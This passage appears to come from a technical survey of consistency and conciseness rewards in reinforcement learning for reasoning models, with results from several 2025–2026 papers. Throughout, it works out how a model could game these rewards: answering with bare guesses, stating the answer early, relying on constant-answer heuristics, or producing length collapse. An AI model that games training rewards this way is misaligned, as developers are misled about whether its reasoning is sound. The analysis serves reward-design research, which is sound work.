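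Legal and medical arguments can't be checked by running a program. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) instead compares each step with the other responses in the same group. The model in training judges whether each of the others supports the step, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The weight of each comparison depends on the other response's outcome reward. This can expose a false claim that appears in only one response, but if most of the group makes the same mistake, those responses will count as support for one another. If correct answers carry more weight, a response that reaches the right answer by luck will also add support for its flawed steps wherever they appear in other responses.

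## Consistency rewards that make the model answer again

A training program can check whether an answer follows from the reasoning before it without using a judge model. It keeps the reasoning fixed, changes something that shouldn't matter, makes the model answer again and rewards agreement between the two answers. Answering again takes little compute because an answer is only a few tokens long, and the program can compare the two answers without interpreting the text before them.

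Two matching answers do not show that the model's reasoning is sound. An answer is stable if it stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as reordering the options. It agrees with the reasoning if the reasoning supports it. Soundness also requires the steps of the reasoning to be valid. A model that always chose the longest option would give stable answers regardless of the order of the options, and an argument from a false premise can agree perfectly with its answer.

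The medical experiment's one-sentence response about itchy eyes is a good test case. It names ketotifen eye drops and then answers B. The answer agrees with the text, but the response gives no reasons, so its reasoning is not sound. None of the studies reports a result for this response, so we can only infer its reward from their formulas.

### Shuffling the options

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, work with multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Their method, ACRE, adds four steps to GRPO:

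1. The model writes its reasoning and a first answer.
2. A program puts the options in a new order.
3. The model receives the reordered question together with its original reasoning, and gives only a second answer.
4. The program compares the two answers with each other and with the reference, and adds a bonus to the usual reward.

The table gives the bonuses that worked best. The last column takes the accuracy reward as 1 and leaves out the format reward.

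| First answer | Second answer | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

A correct answer that the reasoning doesn't support loses only 0.1. Suppose that the second answer always follows the reasoning in the four responses from the beginning of the report. Response 1 derives the correct option and names its content, so it earns 2. Response 2 says only that "C" fits best, and C is a different option after the shuffle, so it earns 1.9. Response 3 argues for B but answers C, which also earns 1.9, and Response 4 derives C but answers B, which earns 0.9. The advantages are about +0.72, +0.50, +0.50 and −1.72. Training would therefore reinforce Response 3's argument for the wrong option almost as strongly as under an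 outcome reward, which gave it +0.58.

The bonus makes a much larger difference when the first answer is wrong. If the reasoning then leads to the correct option on the second attempt, the response earns 0.9 instead of nothing. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer is common in some models. On MMVU, a test of expert knowledge about videos, 18.4% of responses from an earlier model, Video-R1-7B, fit this pattern, while 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a correct answer. The model answered about 63% of the questions correctly, so roughly half of its wrong answers seem to have followed correct reasoning. For this model, the outcome reward penalized correct reasoning much more often than it rewarded lucky guesses.

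An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this reading. They raised the bonus in the second and third rows to 1, so that a correct first answer earned the same total whatever the second answer was. Accuracy on MMVU was still 64.5%, compared with 65.6% at a bonus of 0.9 and 60.8% with ordinary GRPO. Most of the gain evidently didn't depend on penalizing contradictions among correct answers. They compared the weights on MMVU itself, so the 65.6% is probably a little high.

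#### Two measures that move apart

Huang and colleagues measured agreement by asking GPT-4o-mini whether each answer was consistent with the reasoning. They measured stability as the share of answers that stayed the same after a shuffle, with the reasoning held fixed. The table gives both measures for MMVU. All three models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had the same supervised training.

| Training | Agreement | Stability | Accuracy |
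|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 82.3% | 31.4% | 61.3% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 79.7% | 49.8% | 60.8% |
| Supervised, then ACRE | 82.8% | 74.6% | 65.6% |

GRPO lowered agreement slightly but raised stability by more than 18 points, so neither measure can be used in place of the other. ACRE brought agreement back to about its level after supervised training. When people checked 50 responses from each model, they found agreement of 86% for the supervised model, 82% for GRPO and 86% for ACRE, a difference of two responses.

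According to Huang and colleagues, stability is low after supervised training because the worked examples often end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After the options are shuffled, C labels a different option, but the model still repeats the letter. Two random guesses among four options would match 25% of the time. The supervised model's stability on another test, VideoMME, is only 12.5%, which suggests that it systematically copies the letter.

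A derivation can be valid at every step and still fail when the options are shuffled, because it ends in an option's letter. Some of ACRE's rise to 74.6% may therefore come from a change in wording, with the model learning to name the option's content instead. The rise was also much smaller on VideoMME, where stability went from 25.6% with GRPO to 29.6% with ACRE.

The ketotifen response would get full marks on this check and earn 2 points, because its text names the drug and the model would choose ketotifen wherever the program moved it. A careful derivation that ended in "so the answer is B" would probably earn 1.9.

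ACRE improved average accuracy over GRPO by 2.2 points on three video tests and by 1.5 points on two mathematics tests. The gain was 4.8 points on MMVU but only 0.3 on VideoMME. In one comparison, the extra answers increased training time by 24%.

### Measuring how likely the answer is

A second answer is a coarse signal because it is either right or wrong. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) use a probability instead. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on first-person videos, with questions about what the person filming should do next. After ordinary GRPO, one response suggested moving a golf ball to the tee but then answered "hit ball with club".

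Their method depends on a reference model, which starts as a copy of the model in training and then follows it slowly. Every ten steps, its parameters move about 0.5% of the way toward the current model's. The bonus works as follows:

1. Keep only the responses with correct answers.
2. Give the reference model the question, the video and a response's reasoning, and calculate the average probability it assigns to the tokens of the answer.
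3. Lower any average above 0.95 to 0.95.
4. Add 0.5 to the reward of each response whose value is at least the average of the kept responses minus 0.01.

In symbols, where $x$ is the question with its video, $\tau$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer:

$$p = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x, \tau, a_{<i}), \qquad \tilde{p} = \min(p,\, 0.95)$$

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{acc}}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\tilde{p} \ge \text{mean}(\tilde{p}) - 0.01\big]$$

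Restricting the bonus to correct answers keeps the model from earning it with a bad argument that leads convincingly to a wrong option. ACRE gives 0.3 in that case. But the restriction also means that sound reasoning followed by the wrong option, which was the common mismatch in Video-R1, earns nothing.

The cap removes the incentive to make the text more and more emphatic about its conclusion. Suppose three correct responses have likelihoods of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99. Their mean is 0.98, so without the cap the first response falls below the threshold of 0.97 and loses the bonus. With the cap, all three count as 0.95 and receive the bonus.

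Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assess whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer. They also tested accuracy at three levels, the hardest with unfamiliar places and kinds of task. Their full method removes GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so the table includes a version that removes only that penalty.

| Training | Consistency | Accuracy, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
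| GRPO | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 70.0% | 51.3% |
| Bonus if the reference model's own answer is correct | 86.4% | 49.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 82.4% | 53.4% |

GRPO-CARE raised consistency by 24.5 points and accuracy at the hardest level by 6.7. Removing the drift penalty produced about half of the consistency gain and more than two-thirds of the accuracy gain, so the bonus added about 12 points of consistency and 2 points of accuracy.

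The effect of the drift penalty seems to conflict with the experiments on format rewards, where a stronger penalty stopped models from dropping their reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty falls mostly on the reasoning, which is much longer than the answer, so the reasoning stays close to what the original model would have written while the answer changes. Both findings can hold because a penalty can preserve the reasoning text without preserving its connection to the answer. In line with this explanation, separate penalties for reasoning and answer raised consistency from 61.7% to 76.8%.

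The method in the third row of the table is the closest to ACRE, since the reference model is given the reasoning and generates its own answer. It produced the most consistent responses but was less accurate than GRPO-CARE. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to noise from sampling a single answer.

A bare statement of the correct option would also score well here. Given "ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment", a reference model will assign option B a probability close to 1, so the response reaches the cap and earns the bonus. A careful comparison of two similar drugs might leave that probability at only 0.8 and miss the bonus. Because of the cap, a derivation that also exceeds 0.95 earns the same bonus as the bare statement.

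The reference model also has the question and the video, so it may answer correctly without the reasoning. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this with TraceLift, a method in which a second model, frozen during training, attempts each problem with and without the reasoning. The reward depends on how much the reasoning improves that model's chance of success, so empty reasoning earns nothing. But stating the answer may be the most efficient way to help that model on a hard problem. TraceLift therefore also weights the improvement by a separate score for the quality of the reasoning, and only that score could lower the ketotifen response's reward.

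### Resampling from partial reasoning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, have the model redo the end of its reasoning as well as its answer. They were concerned about guessing on multiple-choice questions. On a set of geometry problems, training with answer options had improved accuracy by 5.6%, while training without them, so that the model had to produce the answer itself, had improved it by 12.0%.

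For each response, their method takes these steps:

1. Keep the beginning of the reasoning, typically the first 80%.
2. Add a small amount of random noise to the image.
3. Have the model continue from that point to a new answer.
4. Repeat this several times, usually four, with a different strength of noise each time.
5. Count the distinct answers.

If $N$ is the number of options, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of distinct answers and $c$ a weight, the bonus is:

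$$r_{\text{con}} = \frac{c\,(N - |\mathcal{A}|)}{N}$$

With four options, four continuations that all end in B earn 0.75c, and continuations that end in B, B, C and D earn 0.25c. The count of different answers ignores how often each one appears, so three Bs and one C earn the same as two Bs and two Cs.

The bonus doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. Wang and colleagues assume that correct reasoning always leads to the correct option, while flawed reasoning leads to several different ones. To check the first part, they took responses with correct reasoning, removed the final answer and resampled it four times. The average number of distinct answers was between 1.0 and 1.1, as they expected.

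However, flawed reasoning can also produce consistent answers. A model that guesses evenly among four options would give about 2.7 distinct answers in four attempts, by their formula for the expected number, and earn 0.32c. A model whose flawed reasoning leads it to the same option 90% of the time would earn about 0.65c, not far below the maximum of 0.75c. A model that had learned to choose A on every question would earn the maximum each time, although it would still lose the accuracy reward whenever A was wrong.

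The easiest way to earn this bonus is to state the answer early. The first 80% of the ketotifen sentence still names the drug, so almost every continuation will end in B, and noise in an image would hardly matter. A derivation that reaches its conclusion in the last fifth of the text is more likely to lose the bonus, because each continuation has to complete the argument again.

Yu and colleagues also cut reasoning short, but their reward for causal importance is low when an early part of the text is enough to determine the answer. They therefore treat a stable continuation as evidence of unnecessary reasoning, while the consistency bonus treats it as evidence of reliable reasoning. Removing the stated conclusion before resampling, as Yu and colleagues do for their sufficiency score, would make the bonus harder to earn by stating an answer without reasoning. The program would have to remove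 the drug's name as well as the answer letter.

The bonus raised average accuracy on six tests with each of four training algorithms:

| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8% | 65.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 64.5% |

The bonus raised accuracy by 7.7 points with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, partly because RLOO did poorly without it. Without the bonus, RLOO scored below the 58.6% that supervised training reached on the same questions. With GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the studies discussed so far, the gain was under a point. The paper's abstract describes the extra computation as negligible, but training time rose from 12.5 to 17.2 hours in the paper's own measurements.

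People also checked the reasoning behind 600 correct answers from the original model and 600 from the model trained with the bonus. They found unfaithful reasoning in 25.0% of the original model's answers and 21.2% of the trained model's. This modest improvement is the most direct evidence on soundness for any of these rewards, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

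### Pairing answers in the worst way

A consistency reward can replace a reward for correct answers. Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, trained models on true-or-false questions about the positions and sizes of objects in photographs, without using the correct answers. If a model says that a boy is to the left of a cat, it should say the opposite after a program mirrors the photograph. Other edits, such as a slight change of colour, should not affect the answer. A program can check both cases by comparing the model's answers before and after the edit, without needing the correct answer.

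In this method, the model writes new reasoning for each version of the question, whereas the other methods hold the reasoning fixed. The $K$ responses to the original must then be paired with the $K$ responses to the changed version for comparison. If the pairs were random, a model that guessed by tossing a coin could earn half the reward. Uscidda and colleagues instead use the pairing with the fewest consistent pairs, which they call minimal consistency.

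Suppose the answers should be opposite, and the model answers "true" three times out of four on the original and once out of four on the mirrored version. The program pairs the single "true" on the mirrored version with a "true" on the original, and the single "false" on the original with a "false" on the mirrored version. The other two pairs have opposite answers and earn the reward. In general, the number of rewarded pairs is the difference between the two counts of "true".

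For a coin-tossing model, each count has a variance of $K/4$, so their difference has a variance of $K/2$. The difference is approximately normal, which makes its average size $\sqrt{K/\pi}$. Dividing by the $K$ pairs gives the expected reward per response:

$$E[r] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi K}}$$

With eight responses, as in the experiments, this is about 0.20 instead of 0.50, and it shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

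The result covers random guessing but not systematic mistakes. A model that always answered "true" would be consistent whenever the correct answer should stay the same. Uscidda and colleagues apply each change with a probability of one half, so the correct answer should stay the same in about half the pairs, and the constant answer would earn about 0.5 on average. A bad rule of thumb can earn more. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model judges which object is closer by how low it appears in the image. Mirroring the photograph or swapping the objects in the question doesn't change which object this rule picks, so the model's answers can be wrong and still earn the full reward.

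Even so, accuracy rose nearly as much as it did with an answer key. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it went from 63.4% to 76.8%, compared with 79.6% when the reward used correct answers. With random pairing, it reached 74.7%. In a larger experiment that combined all four tasks, accuracy was 83.8% without an answer key and 82.6% with a key in which 20% of the answers were wrong. The models were presumably accurate enough on spatial relations that their consistent answers were mostly correct. On subjects where a model gives consistent but wrong answers, the same reward would reinforce them.

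Apart from a format check, the reward depends only on the two sets of answers, so it doesn't test the reasoning. A response that says only "the boy is to the left of the cat" would earn as much as a careful analysis of the picture, as long as the answers to the mirrored version were opposite.

### Scoring decisions against the evidence

A lucky guess can pass all of these checks because they compare answers with one another or with an answer key. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, compare each decision with the evidence available at the time. They train agents to gather information over several turns, for example by lifting cups to find a hidden object, and decide when to answer.

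Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible. The simulator that runs the task knows its rules, so it can calculate the exact probability of every answer given what the agent has seen. An automated teacher uses these probabilities to look ahead and value each possible action. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the agent's action:

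$$R = \log \pi^*(u \mid b)$$

Here $u$ is the action, $b$ the set of exact probabilities and $\pi^*$ the teacher's policy. Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, and the object could be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting either of those cups earns about 0. Naming cup 4 earns −7.42, whether or not the object is there.

The reward doesn't depend on the line where the model states its belief about possible answers. But each update changes the probability of the whole turn, so this line becomes more likely if a good decision follows it.

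Before training, the models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where their own line still listed several possibilities and the evidence was insufficient, depending on the model and the task. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by 17.1 points on average.

Training did not make the lines consistently more accurate, and at the same level of evidence the trained agents' answers were no more accurate than the untrained agents'. The trained agents improved by waiting for more evidence. Their decisions came to agree with their stated beliefs, though the beliefs did not generally improve.

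Rewarding the stated beliefs directly did not help. Sin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on a smaller sample, using different parts of the reward for each. HiddenGames contains new games from the training tasks, and the agent had never seen Pro-Worlds or RoboQuest.

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
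| Stated belief only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

An early announcement fails this check when it is a guess. Sin and colleagues calculate that an agent gets −7.42 if it writes "cup 4" and submits that answer while cup 2 is still possible. Once the evidence leaves only cup 4, the same statement earns a high reward, with or without an explanation.

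The method needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and rule some out as evidence arrives, but an exam question gives the model all its evidence at the start. On the question about itchy eyes, the exact probability of ketotifen would already be 1, so the reward would favour the correct option immediately and the one-sentence response would pass, as it does with an outcome reward.

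## Conciseness rewards

The one-sentence response about ketotifen also takes very little computation to generate, and many developers reward that directly. Zhu and Li (2025) point out in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* that long reasoning uses computing time and keeps users waiting. Much of it is redundant, because a model often finds the correct answer on its first attempt and then checks it again or solves the problem another way.

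*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares responses to an easy question that asks when x²/(x − 3)² is at least 0. A fraction of two squares is never negative, so the answer is every number except 3, where the fraction is undefined. A model trained with an ordinary outcome reward went through numbered steps and separately confirmed that x = 0 qualifies. A model trained with a length reward made the same argument just as soundly in two sentences. A model trained with a different length reward wrote only the answer.

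Long responses are also wrong more often. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) measured this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. On MATH-500, its correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Hard questions lead to both long responses and wrong answers, so the gap doesn't prove that length causes errors.

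### Four common forms

In this table, $\ell$ is the number of tokens in a response and $L$ is the maximum allowed.

| Form | Reward for a correct answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every response | $1 - 0.3\,\ell/L$ | $-0.3\,\ell/L$ |
| Penalty on correct answers only | $1 - \gamma\ell$ | 0 |
| Relative to the group | $1 + \lambda$ | $\min(0, \lambda)$ |
| Scaled by difficulty | $1 - wz$ | 0 |

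Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested the penalty applied to every response. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analysed the penalty applied only to correct responses, where $\gamma$ is the amount deducted for each token.

The group-relative form comes from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It uses

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

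so the shortest response in a group gets +0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. In the running example, the bare guess has 12 tokens and the full derivation 600. The guess would earn 1.5 and the derivation only 0.5, although both answers are correct.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the difficulty-scaled form. In this paper, $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response's length exceeds the average for correct responses. The weight $w$ grows with the number of correct responses. With the paper's settings and eight responses per question, $w$ is about 0.07 when two are correct and 0.16 when all eight are.

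### When guessing earns more than reasoning

A length penalty can make guessing the better strategy even when reasoning is more accurate. Suppose a model can answer a multiple-choice question by reasoning, which takes 800 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, or by making an informed guess, which takes 10 tokens and succeeds 45% of the time.

With the correct-only penalty and $\gamma = 0.0005$, a correct derivation earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so reasoning earns 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on average. A correct guess earns 0.995, so guessing earns about 0.45. If $p$ is the success rate, and $r$ and $g$ stand for reasoning and guessing, the two strategies break even at

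$$\gamma^* = \frac{p_r - p_g}{p_r \ell_r - p_g \ell_g}$$

which is about 0.000315 here. The table varies only the success rate of the guess.

| Success rate of guessing | Break-even $\gamma$ | Share of a correct derivation's reward lost at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (informed guess) | 0.000315 | 25% |
| 25% (blind guess among four options) | 0.000733 | 59% |
| 2% (open-ended answer) | 0.00121 | 97% |

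On the open-ended question at $\gamma = 0.0005$, guessing earns about 0.02 and reasoning still earns 0.36. Guessing would earn more only if the penalty removed almost all of the reward for reasoning. A penalty that is safe for open-ended mathematics can therefore be far too high for multiple-choice questions.

Penalizing every response lowers the break-even penalty per token from 0.000315 to about 0.00019, because the penalty then applies to the 800 tokens of reasoning even when the answer is wrong. A minimum length, like the 100-character rule for the multilingual models, would lengthen the guess slightly but hardly change the result.

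Wang and colleagues' results fit this calculation. They used different length rewards to train models on mathematics problems, and also tested the models on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with four options each. The "cosine" reward in the table varies smoothly with length.

| Model and reward | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
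| Qwen2.5-7B, answer only | 29.8% | 628 | 78.2% | 536 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, group-relative | 32.3% | 88 | 66.4% | 302 |
| Llama3.1-8B, answer only | 31.3% | 549 | 28.8% | 599 |
| Llama3.1-8B, cosine | 25.8% | 7 | 10.0% | 11 |

On GPQA, the Qwen model's responses became 86% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.5 points, a gain of about five questions that could be chance. The Llama model stopped reasoning altogether and scored about what blind guessing would, but its accuracy fell by only 5.5 points. On MATH-500, where the answers are open-ended, it lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy. The models didn't learn to be brief by training on multiple-choice questions, so the GPQA figures show only how little accuracy they lose on such a test when they answer briefly. If they were trained on similar questions, the reward for saving tokens would be offset by only a small loss of accuracy.

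### Length collapse

Length collapse is a sudden fall in response length during training, usually with a fall in accuracy. Lee and colleagues studied it by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with 16 responses per question. With a length penalty on every response, the average length on MATH-500 fell from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.0%.

They attribute the collapse to how GRPO handles penalties on long wrong answers. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, a long wrong answer gets a slightly lower advantage than a short wrong one. This pressure is weak, but it acts at almost every step. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the size of the penalty, just as it cancelled the small weight on format in the earlier example, so a tiny penalty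 affects the advantages as much as a large one.

Lee and colleagues also claim, mistakenly, that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more alike. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. But the advantages are as large when the lengths in a group differ by only a few tokens as when they differ by thousands, so training keeps shortening responses that are already short.

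A group of 16 answers is rarely all wrong except on hard questions. If a model answers correctly 20% of the time, 2.8% of groups are all wrong. At 70%, this practically never happens. A strong model produces many more all-correct groups, about 19% at a success rate of 90%. In those groups, a brevity bonus for correct answers creates the same pressure to shorten answers, and that pressure doesn't fade.

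#### Small penalties on wrong answers

To isolate the cause, Lee and colleagues kept the bonus for short correct answers fixed and varied the weight $\beta$ of the length term for wrong answers. They trained two runs without that term. The table gives MATH-500 results at step 1,200, and the step they marked as the start of the collapse.

| Run | Accuracy | Tokens | Collapse began |
|---|---|---|---|
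| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | |
| β = 0, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 | No collapse |
| β = 0, another run | 59.6% | 591 | Step 600 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 | Step 600 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 | Step 800 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 | Step 1,000 |

They conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers predisposes training to collapse, and that removing it is necessary but not sufficient to prevent collapse. The formula they give for these runs doesn't support that conclusion. Their theory assumes a penalty that grows with length, but the formula subtracts $\beta(1 - \ell/L)$ from the reward for a wrong answer, which penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. If the formula is right, this term should have slowed the collapse, which did begin later at higher β. The bonus for short correct answers is then the more likely cause, and it also explains the collapse at β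 = 0.

In another of their comparisons, GRPO-LEAD, a published method that gives every wrong answer the same −1 whatever its length, also collapsed, to 55.8% accuracy. Penalizing wrong answers for being long may well be harmful, but a collapse can happen without it.

#### Collapse with and without a rising reward

The collapsed models did not always earn more reward. Applying the uniform penalty to the MATH-500 results gives an average reward of roughly 0.68 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at step 1,200. Training apparently produced a higher-reward model and then continued past it, which is a failure of optimization more than reward hacking.

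When Wang and colleagues used the cosine reward, the reward kept rising while responses shrank. They use the term "length collapse" only for this case. When they used a penalty that depended on difficulty, the reward fell along with response length, which they call "training collapse". A developer who watches only the reward would notice training collapse but not length collapse.

Responses can also shrink when the reward has no length term, as they did under the consistency reward in *CLARITY*. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four problems that it never solved. Every advantage was zero, so the only training signal was the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The responses quickly fell below 80 tokens, probably because short responses incur less of that penalty.

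#### Designs that stayed stable

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on accuracy alone was stable, kept accuracy at 88.8% and still shortened responses by 26%. They also report that training stayed stable with penalties triggered by a fixed length threshold, since small differences in length on the same side of the threshold have no effect.

The correct-only run that avoided collapse scored 84.4% on MATH-500, but most of its loss in accuracy showed up on harder tests. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, about the same as the collapsed models.

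Their proposed remedy, ACOER, gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers and adds two safeguards:

- It compares each length with a budget that follows the recent average length of correct responses, and this budget never falls below 512 tokens.
- It raises the weight of the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% if accuracy has fallen by two points or more.

ACOER reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction, and kept its accuracy on OlympiadBench. On the hardest of the five MATH-500 levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These figures come from a single training run. The simple correct-only reward collapsed in only one of its two runs, so one success is weak evidence that the safeguards prevent collapse.

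### Adjusting the penalty to the question

Peng and colleagues identify two faults in the simple correct-only penalty. One concerns the average against which GRPO compares each response. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct and $\bar\ell$ is their average length, a correct response has this advantage before division by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar\ell\right)$$

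A fair comparison would subtract the full average length $\bar\ell$, but wrong answers reduce the amount subtracted because they earn 0 and carry no length penalty. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, both have 800 tokens, and $\gamma = 0.0005$. The penalty lowers each correct response's advantage by 0.3, even though the two are equally long. If all eight were correct at 800 tokens, the penalty would not change any response's advantage.

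Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect in this example. Both correct responses then have an advantage of about +1.73, the same as without a penalty. The fault is therefore more serious in algorithms that skip the division.

The other fault is that a fixed penalty per token doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the question. Hard questions need longer derivations, so their solutions lose more reward. A penalty low enough for those questions may leave a lot of redundant text in answers to easy ones.

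The proposed method, DDCA, compares the lengths of correct responses only with one another and multiplies the result by the share of correct responses in the group:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta\,\frac{n}{G}\left(s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_j\right), \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

$A_i^{\text{acc}}$ is the advantage from correctness alone, and $s_i$ is a length score between 0 and 1 that is higher for longer responses. The sum is over the other correct responses. On a hard question with few correct responses, the length term almost disappears.

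| Training of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 4,662 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| DDCA | 86.2% | 3,248 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| DDCA without difficulty scaling | 86.3% | 3,044 | 21.9% | 8,992 |
| DDCA without the separate comparison | 86.5% | 3,973 | 25.4% | 11,111 |

Removing the difficulty scaling lowered the AIME score by 4.6 points, which supports the second diagnosis, although the exam has only 30 problems. The evidence for the first diagnosis is weaker. If wrong answers made the penalty too harsh, leaving them in the comparison should have produced shorter responses and lower accuracy. Instead, responses were longer and accuracy barely changed.

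The simple penalty also reduced accuracy most on easy questions. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, another small reasoning model, it cut responses to GSM8K problems from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. On the harder AIME, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. A penalty that was too lenient on easy questions would not have had this effect. DDCA kept GSM8K accuracy at 86.9% with 672 tokens.

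These methods estimate a question's difficulty from the model's success rate, which guessing inflates. If the model can't solve a question but guesses correctly 45% of the time, the question will look moderately easy. The length term will then be strong, and the model can earn it by guessing without any reasoning.

#### Long correct answers that lose

Length terms can also reverse the sign of an advantage. When most of a group is correct, a long correct answer can fall below the group's average reward, and training then makes it less likely. Tan and colleagues found that wrong answers can likewise get a positive advantage. Their reward gives −1 to a response that exceeds the maximum length. If one of eight responses does so and the other seven are wrong but within the limit, those seven each get an advantage of about +0.38.

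They correct this by setting any positive advantage of a wrong answer to zero and raising every correct answer to at least the smallest positive advantage in the group. With these rules, a guess can still get a larger advantage than a derivation, but it can't make the derivation's advantage negative.

They also reduce the advantage of redundant text. A separate model finds the sentence where the response first reaches the correct answer, and a program counts signs of further checking after it. The more signs the program finds, the less credit the later text gets for a correct answer. This suits a derivation followed by repeated checks, but it would also treat an explanation that follows an early answer, as in the medical experiment, as redundant.

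### A model that scores conciseness

A token count can't distinguish a repeated check from a necessary step. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a 3-billion-parameter model to rate a solution's conciseness from 0.1 to 1. They trained it on 65,878 solutions. A larger model had written each solution in either a concise or a redundant version, and another model had rated it for repetition, irrelevant steps and wordiness.

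The rating counts only if the answer is correct:

$$R = r_{\text{ans}}\,\big[1 + \alpha c\,(s + d)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the rating and $\alpha$ is its weight, which was 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The term $s$ falls from 1 to about 0.37 during training, and $d$ rises from 1 to about 2.72 as the share of correct responses in the group increases.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.5% on five tests, compared with 39.3% for the answer-only reward, and its responses were 20% shorter. Replacing the multiplication with a weighted sum lowered the outcome reward on validation questions by 9.8%. Making the bonus depend on correctness therefore seems to matter, as in ACOER and DDCA.

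But the bonus can be much larger than the reward for correctness. Early in training, on a question the model answers correctly half the time, a correct answer rated 1 earns about 3.65. An informed guess that is right 45% of the time would earn about 1.64 on average if the scoring model also rated it 1. Reasoning that succeeds 60% of the time would need a rating of about 0.66 to match it. The scoring model may well give a bare answer a lower rating, since its instructions specify brevity without loss of quality. But it was trained only on solutions, so its ratings of bare answers are hard to predict.

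The instructions also call for low ratings for "additional confirmation or verification". Such text is often redundant, but missing checks were the most common flaw that Mang and colleagues found in correct answers, and a reward that discourages checking could make them more common.

### Shorter responses with similar accuracy

Many experiments have shortened responses with little loss of accuracy, some without rewarding brevity. Fatemi and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on eight mathematics problems, using PPO and a reward for correct, boxed answers. PPO's loss is an average over tokens, so a given reward has a stronger effect on each token of a short response. This favours short responses when most answers are correct, but when most are wrong, it penalizes long responses least, so responses grow longer.

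| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
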